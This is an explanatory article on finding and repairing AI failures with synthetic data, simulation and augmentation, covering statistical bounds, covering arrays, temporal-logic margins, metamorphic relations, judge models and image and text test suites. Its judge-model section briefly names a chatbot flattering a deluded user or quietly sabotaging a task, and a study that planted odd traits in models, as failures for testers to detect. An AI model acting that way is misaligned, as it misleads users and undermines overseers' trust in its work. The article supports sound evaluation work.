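# Using synthetic data, simulation and data augmentation to find and repair failures in AI systems

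## Why recorded data miss failures, and what generated data can add

Much of the data that developers use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems is recorded, such as photographs, driving logs and transcripts of conversations. These recordings include plenty of ordinary cases but very few of the cases in which a system fails badly. Developers therefore also create cases by altering recorded examples (data augmentation), having a program or generative model produce new ones (synthetic data), or running the whole system in an artificial environment that reacts to what it does (simulation). They aim to find failures before the public encounters them, then train the system until the failures stop. Researchers were doing this with road-following neural networks in the late 1980s, and the practice now extends to image recognition, robots, self-driving cars, chatbots and AI agents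 that operate software for people. How much developers can conclude from the results depends on how closely the created cases resemble real ones.

A driverless taxi accident on October 2, 2023, illustrates these failures. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a taxi that Cruise was operating without a driver. The taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software then misclassified the impact as a lateral collision and ordered the car to pull over out of traffic, which pulled the person forward. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, but it is dangerous when somebody is lying in front of the car. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often this could recur, and arrived at one collision with a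 risk of serious injury per 10 million to 100 million miles.

The *system under test* is the model, agent or vehicle software whose failures a tester is looking for, in this case the car's software. A *failure mode* is a recurring error that could cause many different accidents. Here, the error is that the car moves off although a person is low on the ground in its path. The *task space* is all the situations and requests that a system may have to handle, and the *real distribution* is the cases that come up in actual use, with their actual frequencies. The real distribution of city driving contains almost no cases in which another vehicle hits a pedestrian, who then lands in front of the car.

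### How much a clean record can show

The obvious remedy is to record more. Some arithmetic shows how far that goes. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials, drawn from the real distribution, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, hence n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, hence p ≈ 3/n

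The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is nearly −p when p is small. Medicine has long used this "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out to surgeons reporting no complications that 300 operations without one are still compatible with a complication rate of one in a hundred. The bound is inversely proportional to n, so ruling out a failure ten times as rare takes ten times as many trials. 3/n is the best case, since a single observed failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

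In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Another language model then graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. In a sample of that size, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% (3/n again) to have a 95% chance of appearing even once. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million would have only about a 10% chance of appearing, yet a service that handled ten million conversations a day would produce about ten such replies daily.

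The problem is far worse in driving, because the failures that matter most are so rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 American road-death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. For lesser harms, far fewer miles are needed. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse. By the same arithmetic, ruling out the one failure mode in Cruise's estimate, at the estimated rate, would take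 30 million to 300 million miles without that failure.

The 400-year estimate rests on an old assumption of a hundred-car fleet. In a December 2025 mailing-list thread on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant noted that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but it does less to undermine the method's conclusion. As Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in the same thread, the inference assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same throughout, and developers change driving software all the time. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero unless the developer has another argument that the old miles still apply to the new version. The miles also have to be driven on public roads, where the failures being counted injure people.

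Collecting recordings of a failure can be slow even after the failure is known. In 2025 driverless cars operated by Waymo repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo updated its software in November and collected data on the school district's buses in December, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, apparently so that its cars would better recognise the buses' signals. Also in December, it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, the most recent on January 12, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since its update. Both statements can be true, because calculating a violation rate requires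 knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Each recorded violation shows only one bus on one street in one lighting condition, but a repair also has to work for other buses, streets and lighting conditions.

### Altering, generating and simulating

Data augmentation starts from a real example and changes it, for instance by blurring an image or rewording a sentence. Most of the example stays real, and the developer can often keep the original correct answer or work out the new one. *Synthetic data* is produced by a program, a simulator or a generative model without starting from a particular real example. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, attribute its appeal to the fact that real-world measurements can be slow, expensive and hazardous. They count simulation as one way of producing synthetic data, and a simulator does leave a record that a developer can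 train on. For testing, simulation differs from other synthetic data because the surroundings respond to what the system does. A thousand generated pictures of people lying on asphalt can test whether a car's vision detects them, but only a simulation can show what happens after the car decides to pull over.

Training on generated data goes back decades. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it entirely on 1,200 artificial road images, because real images would have had to cover many conditions and a change in the camera's angle would have made them all useless. The network's input images were 30 by 32 pixels, a resolution at which real and simulated roads are hard to tell apart. After 40 passes through the artificial images, the network chose a nearly correct steering direction on about 90%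 of new artificial ones. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second.

Within a few years, Pomerleau had stopped training his driving network on artificial roads. Generating them took six hours of computing, and multi-lane or off-road driving would have needed prohibitively complex scene generators. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he instead trained the network on live camera images while a person drove, and immediately ran into problems with recorded data. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording never shows how to return there after an error. The network would also lose its ability to take curves during a long straight stretch.

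His solution was to augment the data. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to six degrees off course, and a simple steering model calculated the correct direction for each. Together with a store of 200 varied examples, this let the network learn a road in about five minutes and drive at up to 20 miles per hour. The added images showed situations that are missing from recordings of good driving, and nobody had to steer the van off course to collect them.

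### Three questions about failure

A tester who can produce cases at will still has to decide what to use them for. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. In its notation, x is a *disturbance trajectory*, which is everything the surroundings do during a run that the tester can vary. For the Cruise accident, x would include the speed of the other car and the spot where the pedestrian lands. The function f turns x into the resulting course of events, including what the system under test does, and ψ (psi) is a requirement, such as "after hitting a person, the car stays where it is". f(x) ∉ ψ means that the run violates the requirement.

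*Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

One such x is a proof that the system can fail. It may be absurdly improbable, a pedestrian dropping from a bridge, because nothing in the formula concerns probability. The second task adds it. Let p(x) be the probability density of x in the environment, which the tester draws up from expert knowledge or estimates from data. The *most likely failure* is then

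the x that maximises p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

This tells a developer which version of a failure to worry about first. It does not tell how worried to be in total, as a system may have one fairly likely failure, or thousands of unlikely ones that together cause more harm. For that one needs the *failure probability*:

P_fail = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ]

Here 1{…} is 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases drawn from p(x). The rule of three gives an upper bound on this failure probability, which Corso and colleagues consider important for acceptance and certification. Search algorithms are used for the first two tasks, but the third requires estimators that can handle rare events.

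The survey is about machines such as cars and aircraft, but the formulas also apply to language models if x is a conversation, or the sequence of messages and tool results that an agent receives. Sheahan and Carroll estimated failure probabilities in this sense, using WildChat to approximate p(x).

When falsification finds no failures, the system may be safe, or the search may have covered the wrong cases. Searching longer without finding any raises confidence but doesn't quantify it. The rule of three does, but only for independent trials drawn from the distribution that matters.

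### Three ways in which generated cases mislead

Generated cases hardly ever come from that distribution. A generator or simulator has its own *synthetic distribution*, which is the set of cases it produces and how often it produces each one. Researchers use the term *reality gap*, or sim-to-real gap, for any difference between synthetic and real conditions that changes how the system behaves or how often it fails. The term covers three different faults.

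**Cases are missing.** ALVINN's road generator could prepare the network only for single-lane roads, so more images from it would not have shown how the network handled a second lane. Liu and David warn that simulated data tend to lack the noise and rare events of real data, which is a problem when rare events are the reason for simulating. Recordings borrowed from elsewhere can also lack relevant cases. WildChat, for example, contains hardly any work by agents that use tools over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such work as for the other kinds.

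**Cases have the wrong frequencies.** Suppose a car fails on 2% of trips in rain and 0.1% of dry trips. If it rains on half of the simulated trips but only 5% of real ones, the simulated failure rate is 1.05%, while the real rate is about 0.2%. The simulation overstates the failure rate by a factor of about five, even if every simulated trip is realistic. If rain were rarer in the simulation than in reality, the simulation would understate the failure rate.

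**The simulated surroundings respond wrongly.** Liu and David mention friction and sensor delays among the things simulators leave out. At 15 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds three metres to the stopping distance, so a car that stops two metres short of a pedestrian in a simulator without the delay would hit the pedestrian on a real street. In tests of language models, the corresponding fault might be a simulated customer who accepts an answer that a real customer would complain about.

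In the notation above, a case is missing if the synthetic distribution gives zero probability to some x that can really occur. Frequencies are wrong if it gives x a nonzero probability that differs from the true one. A wrong response is an error in f. These faults affect different conclusions. When cases are missing, any failure the tester finds still counts, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Wrong frequencies don't affect falsification, but they distort the results of the other two tasks. A tester who knows the real frequencies can correct this by reweighting the results, as in the rain example. Reweighting can't correct a wrong response, which may hide a real failure or produce one that could not happen outside the simulator. Liu and David add that the gap carries over to any model trained in such a simulator. A car that learned to brake without the sensor delay would stop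 three metres too late on the road.

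## Describing the task space and deciding what counts as a failure

Before a tester can check whether f(x) ∉ ψ, someone has to specify which values x can take and how to decide whether a run violates ψ. A computer can't sample from "everything a taxi may meet in the city" or calculate whether an assistant "treated the customer fairly".

### Factors, levels and covering arrays

Testers usually break the task space into *factors*, the things that vary, and give each factor a short list of *levels*. Weather could be a factor with the levels clear, rain, fog and snow. A test case combines one level from every factor. For a driverless car, a natural starting point is its *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the driving system is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. If the domain excludes snow, most tests can leave it out. A tester may still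 want a few trips on which snow starts falling halfway, because the car must then detect that it should stop driving.

Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per simulated run, testing them all would take two years. There are far fewer pairs of values. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720. Every test also covers 45 of these pairs at once, so a small number of tests can include them all. A *covering array* is a list of tests in which any t factors show every combination of their levels at least once, and t is its *strength*. This one has strength 2:

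| Test | Weather | Light | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | empty |
| 2 | dry | night | pedestrian |
| 3 | rain | day | pedestrian |
| 4 | rain | night | empty |

These four tests, instead of the full eight, cover all four combinations in any two of the three columns, but none of them has the car meet a pedestrian on a rainy night.

For ten factors with four levels, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, showed that 24 tests are enough to cover all pairs and that fewer than 19 cannot be. They found the array by simulated annealing, a computer search that makes random changes and becomes less and less willing to accept one that makes the result worse. Their tables also give the smallest arrays then known for higher strengths:

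| Factors covered together | Combinations to cover | Tests in the smallest known array |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 508 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 2,044 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 11,197 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Covering every combination of six factors thus takes about 1% of the exhaustive test, or eight days at a minute per run.

The strength needed depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure. The US standards agency NIST studied this between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most software failures, three or more caused progressively fewer, and all or nearly all failures involved at most six. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary of six studies, puts the maximum at four to six factors but calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

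It is unclear how far this carries over to AI systems. In ordinary software, a fault may be in code that runs only under certain conditions, such as when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2 in NIST's example. A neural network has no such code. Its output depends on thousands of pixels or words together, and a single level such as "rain" covers many different images. Failures of a driving system may still depend on only a few named factors, but NIST's figures are not evidence that they do.

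Testers can also count how many combinations of variable values an existing set of tests covers. NASA (2012) did this for spacecraft tests with 82 variables, most of which had only two levels. The tests covered over 80% of the combinations for far fewer groups of three variables than pairs. The poorly covered groups involved a small number of variables, so the testers know which ones to vary next.

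An array with full coverage at strength 2 can still miss many failures. If a car fails only when three particular levels coincide, an array of 24 tests will often miss that combination, since 24 tests contain at most 24 × 120 = 2,880 of the 7,680 triples. Testing can also miss a dangerous pair that the array includes. Each pair appears in 1.5 tests on average, and if a pair makes the car fail in one run out of ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the failure. The share of failed tests is also not an estimate of the failure probability, because rain appears in roughly a quarter of the tests however rarely it rains.

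A bigger problem is that testers may leave an important factor off the list. They could cover every combination of weather, light and traffic and never test a pedestrian on the ground in front of a car that has just hit them, as happened in the Cruise accident. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, share Liu and David's concern about rare events. They rate simulation and generative models as poor at covering rare events, and real driving data as somewhat better but still limited. These are the researchers' qualitative ratings, not measurements.

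### Taxonomies and measures of variety

Developers can arrange each factor as a tree, or *taxonomy*, with increasingly specific branches, because requests to a language model don't divide neatly into ten factors with four levels. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) automated this in a framework called Simula, described in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*. They used it to generate training data, but developers could use the same trees to organise tests.

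Suppose the developer asks Simula for stories about cats. A model proposes factors such as type of cat, story format and intended audience, then expands each into a tree, for example from domestic cats to shorthairs to British shorthairs. At each branching point, it drafts several lists of subcategories, and a separate call to the model adds, removes and merges entries. Simula then draws nodes from the trees, following rules about which trees go together to avoid combinations such as a horror novel for toddlers. The model turns "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast" into an instruction to write a haiku about a house cat's adventure. If the trees allow 200 combinations of nodes and the developer generates 100 examples, coverage is at most 100/200 = 0.5. Generating 800 examples would allow four versions of every combination.

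The trees can miss categories, and counting covered nodes won't reveal which are missing. When Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with six taxonomies made by experts, the trees contained on average about three quarters of the experts' categories. Without the drafting and revising steps, the model's taxonomies contained only about half. The experts had also missed categories. On conceptual subjects, such as types of harmfulness, Simula added nearly as many relevant new categories as the experts had listed in total.

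Davidson and colleagues also used taxonomies to compare datasets. A model assigned each example to a node, and they calculated the share of nodes at each level of the tree that had at least one example. Real datasets almost always covered less than Simula's, which is unsurprising because Simula draws its examples from such trees. The comparison reveals gaps in the real data only if the trees describe the subject fully, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this.

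Other measures of variety need no categories. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or image, such that similar items get similar numbers. The average distance between embeddings shows how spread out a dataset is, though Davidson and colleagues find such distances too coarse to tell a developer what to add. The *Vendi score*, which Reis and colleagues mention as a measure of diversity, gives an effective number of different examples. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n examples, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With λᵢ for the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

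exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A hundred tests that consist of ten unrelated scenarios, each repeated ten times, score 10.

For numerical factors, Corso and colleagues describe two measures of how well tests fill a space. *Dispersion* is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. Suppose a tester places a pedestrian 10, 20, 30 and 80 metres ahead of a car, where any distance up to 100 metres is possible. The largest gap runs from 30 to 80 metres, so the dispersion is 25 metres. If the car failed at every distance in some stretch longer than 50 metres, it would have failed at least one test, but the tests would miss a failure confined to distances between 50 and 60 metres. *Discrepancy* compares a region's share of the tests with its share of the space. The stretch from 10 to 30 metres has 75% of the tests but 20% of the range, a discrepancy of 0.55. *Star discrepancy* is the largest such difference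 over all regions.

### Rules with a margin

Deciding whether a run has failed is easiest when the requirement concerns quantities that a simulator can measure. Testers can then write it in *signal temporal logic*, which combines comparisons such as "distance below 500" with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. Corso and colleagues give a rule for two aircraft, in which d_h and d_v are their horizontal and vertical separation in feet:

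□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

The box means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

A plain yes or no would treat a flight that barely satisfied the rule like one with miles to spare. Testers therefore also calculate its *robustness*, a margin that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. Each comparison contributes its distance from the threshold. "Or" takes the larger of two margins, "and" takes the smaller, and "always" takes the smallest over the whole run. The aircraft rule amounts to "far enough apart horizontally or far enough apart vertically, always", so its robustness ρ (rho) is

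ρ = min over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

Here is the calculation for an invented flight with measurements at four moments:

| Time | d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2,000 | 40 | 1,500 | −60 | 1,500 |
| 10 s | 900 | 70 | 400 | −30 | 400 |
| 20 s | 450 | 120 | −50 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 s | 1,100 | 160 | 600 | 60 | 600 |

The smallest value in the last column is 20, so the flight satisfied the rule by 20 feet. If the vertical separation at 20 seconds had been 90 feet, the margin would have been −10, a violation. Search algorithms can use the margin to move from harmless runs towards failures.

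However, the margin depends on units and scales. If the separations are 600 and 80 feet at one moment and 400 and 150 feet at another, the margins are 100 and 50, so the first moment looks safer. Dividing each difference by its own threshold changes the margins to 0.2 and 0.5, which reverses the order. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the margin, and that rescaling them requires their range, which a tester may not know beforehand.

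Rules can also be too easy to satisfy. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies a rule against driving into anything, so testers also need to require progress. Corso and colleagues give the example ◇[0,100](d_goal < 10), which requires the vehicle to get within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. The margin for this rule is the largest margin reached during that period, so if the vehicle's closest approach is 4 feet, the margin is 6.

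### Checks without a known answer

Many tasks have no such formula. Software testing normally requires an expected output for each test, which NIST's *Our Research Program* calls a test oracle, and for a million generated street scenes or customer questions nobody has time to write one. A *metamorphic relation* avoids the need for it by comparing the system's answers to two related inputs. If g(x) is the answer to x, and T is a change that ought to make no difference, then

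g(T(x)) = g(x)

A slightly darker photograph should produce the same steering angle, within a small tolerance. A refund request should get the same decision if the customer's name changes. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. In other cases, the output should change in a particular way. Mirroring a road image should turn a left steering angle into an equal right one, and Pomerleau relied on a similar relation when he shifted camera images and calculated the new steering direction.

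A system that refuses every refund passes the name test, because the test checks whether decisions are consistent, not whether they are correct. The change must also be one that shouldn't affect the correct answer. Light haze shouldn't alter a car's speed, but thick fog should, and turning an image of a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Language models also often give different answers to the same request. If a model approves a certain refund 90% of the time, two identical requests will get different decisions in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. A tester therefore also has to repeat the original request unchanged and check whether changing the name produces more disagreement than repetition alone.

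### Judge models

Some failures, such as a chatbot flattering a deluded user or quietly sabotaging a task, are hard to express as a formula or a relation. People can read the transcripts, but not hundreds of thousands of them, so developers often use a *judge model*, a language model that reads each transcript and scores it against a written description of the failure.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and in the paper's benchmarks a score of 7 or more counted as an occurrence. To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared the labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet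 4.5 with 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the humans ranked the transcripts in the same order. Gupta and colleagues point out that these two models had an advantage, because the judge's instructions were refined by looking at those models' mistakes.

A judge can rank transcripts correctly and still miscount failures, because scoring everything a little too high pushes borderline transcripts over the threshold. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared broad bands of scores, and found that Opus and the human labellers agreed most consistently at the low and high ends. The few serious disagreements came from jargon-heavy transcripts and from different readings of borderline behaviour. The researchers also had judges score 50 transcripts five times each. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied much more. Repeated scoring therefore reveals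 some of GPT-5's uncertainty, but it would not reveal an error that a Claude judge makes every time.

Counting failures also requires the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of clean runs it leaves alone. Forty transcripts are too few to establish a high specificity. Even if all 40 were clean and the judge flagged none of them, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 7.5% on its false-alarm rate.

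### Correcting the count of rare failures

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. Among 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 500 of the 99,900 clean runs. So about 85% of the 590 flagged runs are false alarms, and the apparent failure rate is 0.59%, about six times the true one. The same judge would do well on a common behaviour. At a true rate of 30%, it would flag about 27% of runs, and only about 1% of those would be false alarms.

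A tester who knows both error rates can undo the distortion. Write p for the true rate, q for the share of runs that the judge flags, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The flagged runs are real failures that the judge caught plus clean runs that it flagged by mistake:

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the formula gives (0.005895 − 0.005) / 0.895 = 0.001, the correct rate.

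For rare failures, though, the formula needs a very precise value for specificity. Using 99.6% instead of 99.5% doubles the corrected rate to 0.21%, and using 99.4% makes it slightly negative, which is impossible. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 76,000 clean transcripts labelled by hand, and even then the corrected failure rate is uncertain by more than half its value. The error rates also have to apply to the runs being tested. A judge checked on casual conversations may raise more false alarms on long technical ones.

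Having people read the 590 flagged runs is usually cheaper. If the readers are reliable, this removes the false alarms and leaves 90 confirmed failures. Having another judge model check the flagged runs is cheaper still, but the two models may misjudge the same transcripts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The ten failures that the judge missed are among more than 99,000 unflagged runs, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Testers can instead estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, by planting failures. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, instructed models to show ten odd traits, hid the instructions from the judge, and found that for nine of the traits Bloom's scores clearly separated these models from ordinary ones. But a model instructed to misbehave may do so more blatantly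 than one that misbehaves unprompted. If the judge catches 90% of the planted failures but only half of the natural ones, the 90 confirmed cases mean there were 180 real failures, not 100.

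## Making test images and texts by altering, rendering and generating them

Suppose a tester wants to check whether a car's vision system detects a person lying on the road ahead at night. The tester could darken daytime photographs of such scenes (altering), build the scene in 3D and have a program calculate what the camera would see (rendering), or describe the scene to a model that turns text into images (generating). Altering requires a real photograph of somebody lying on a road, and rendering requires 3D models of the person and the street. Generating requires only a sentence, but the picture may not match it.

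### Altering photographs

Alterations are easy to control because the tester knows exactly what has changed, and mild ones don't change the correct answer. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) altered photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Their test, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes in brightness, contrast, shape, pixel size and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

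To score a network on corruption type c, they add up its error rates E at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, whose error rates are written here as A:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

The division makes the types comparable, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The average over all 15 types is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7%. On clean photographs, ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). In three years, networks had improved much more on clean photographs than on corrupted ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruption added, the newer networks had hardly improved on AlexNet.

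The mCE counts every corruption type equally, so it does not estimate how often a particular camera system will fail. A warehouse camera never records snow, for example, while many cameras compress every picture. Some corruptions are also crude, such as ImageNet-C's fog, which is a random pattern laid over a flat photograph, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Other common changes are missing. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no partly hidden, shifted or rotated objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich included small shifts and rotations in a companion test, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a network's answer changes between frames as a picture gradually moves. ImageNet-P needs no labels because it checks a metamorphic relation, namely that the answer should stay the same from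 frame to frame.

The 2019 scores are for networks that developers have long since replaced, and they don't measure the performance of a 2026 *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. A new measurement would also be harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, so that the test would show how networks handle unfamiliar damage. But a developer who trains on billions of pictures from the web can hardly know how many were blurred, foggy or heavily compressed.

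### Altering and composing texts

Altering text takes more care than altering pictures, because changing one word can reverse the correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives testers a grid called CheckList. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and its columns are types of test. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple sentences with known answers. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

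Testers can use templates to produce test sentences. The template for "I didn't love the food" has slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and ten entries per slot would yield 1,000 sentences. A language model suggests words that fit a slot, and the tester sorts them into positive, negative and neutral.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on three commercial services that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, and on two language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained for the same task. The table gives the percentage of cases that each system failed:

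| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | "San Jose" becomes "Denver" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negate a negative at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral statement | "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

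BERT and RoBERTa had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on the usual test data for the task, so a high overall accuracy can hide a nearly complete failure on one kind of sentence. The failures in the last row are less serious than they look, because the two models' training data had only positive and negative labels and so never taught them to give a neutral answer. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model's probability for "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

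A template also repeats its author's mistakes in every sentence it generates. The published list of tests gives "negative" as the expected answer for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes.", which is presumably a misprint. Google's service failed 57.6% of the cases in that test, but the other four systems failed only 3% to 21%, which would be unlikely if they had to label such praise negative. The same mistake in the software would have turned thousands of correct answers into failures. A thousand sentences from one template are also not a thousand independent tests. A model that can't handle the sentence structure may fail nearly all of them, even if customers rarely write that way.

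In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The reported failure rates date from 2019 and 2020 and don't carry over to current language models. Testers can run the same sentences on a current chatbot, but they also need a failure check that can handle its free-text answers.

### Rendering a scene

In photographs, many things vary at once. Mugs tend to stand on tables, indoors, seen from slightly above, so a tester who finds that a classifier misses some mugs can't easily tell why. Rendering lets the tester change one thing at a time. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes software for this. The tester supplies 3D models of objects the classifier should recognise and a set of surroundings, then chooses what may vary, such as the object's orientation, distance from the camera or surface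 texture. The software picks combinations, renders them, runs the classifier on each picture and records the result. The tester can then see a factor's effect by comparing accuracy at each of its values, averaged over the other factors.

Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects from 16 ImageNet classes in random positions against 20 backgrounds, and tested ResNet-18, a small network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Its average accuracy was five times lower in front of a grey pier than in a factory yard. The software drew the positions at random for every background, so position can't explain the difference. Lighting might explain it, because each background also supplies the light that falls on the object. Separating the effects of background and lighting would require varying the light within one background. Factors can also interact. ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at double size,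 but it failed at that size against one brightly lit mountain landscape.

Rendering is particularly useful for testing a suspected cause of failure. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that ResNet-18 recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. The mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the network might be relying on the coffee. They wrote code to fill the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee, then rendered it from angles that showed the inside. The network's prediction stayed the same for all liquids at only 20.7% of these angles. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket". One researcher got from the suspicion to this result in less than a day.

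However, the result holds for one 3D mug, which was a poor stand-in for other mugs. Before the experiments, Leclerc and colleagues rendered every object in an easy position on a white background. ResNet-18 recognised the mug in only 13.4% of these renderings, compared with 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. It recognised the bowl in 17.5% of renderings and 84% of photographs, but the baseball in 100% of renderings and 66% of photographs. Accuracy on these renderings can't be used to estimate real-world accuracy, but comparing renderings of the same object may still reveal what the network relies on.

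### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

To find out whether these failures occur outside the software, Leclerc and colleagues built a detailed 3D model of a studio room and rendered 3D models of real objects in it. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They rebuilt all ten in the studio and photographed them, using a phone app that laid the rendered picture over the camera's view to line up the object.

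In 85% of cases, ResNet-18 was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. Agreement was higher for simple, non-metallic objects such as the bowl, mug and sandal than for the hammer and drill, perhaps because metal reflections are hard to render. Microsoft's *3DB*, a summary of the project, reports that failures on extreme viewpoints were among those that carried over from renderings to photographs.

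The 85% is the average of two rates. The *negative predictive value* is the share of rendered failures that were also failures in the studio, so it measures how far a tester can trust a failure found by rendering. The *positive predictive value* is the share of rendered successes that were also successes in the studio. If it is low, rendering misses real failures. An average of 85% could mean 85% for both, or 100% for one and 70% for the other. Leclerc and colleagues report both values for every object, but each value is based on five scenes. Even five matches out of five are compatible with a true rate of only 55%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

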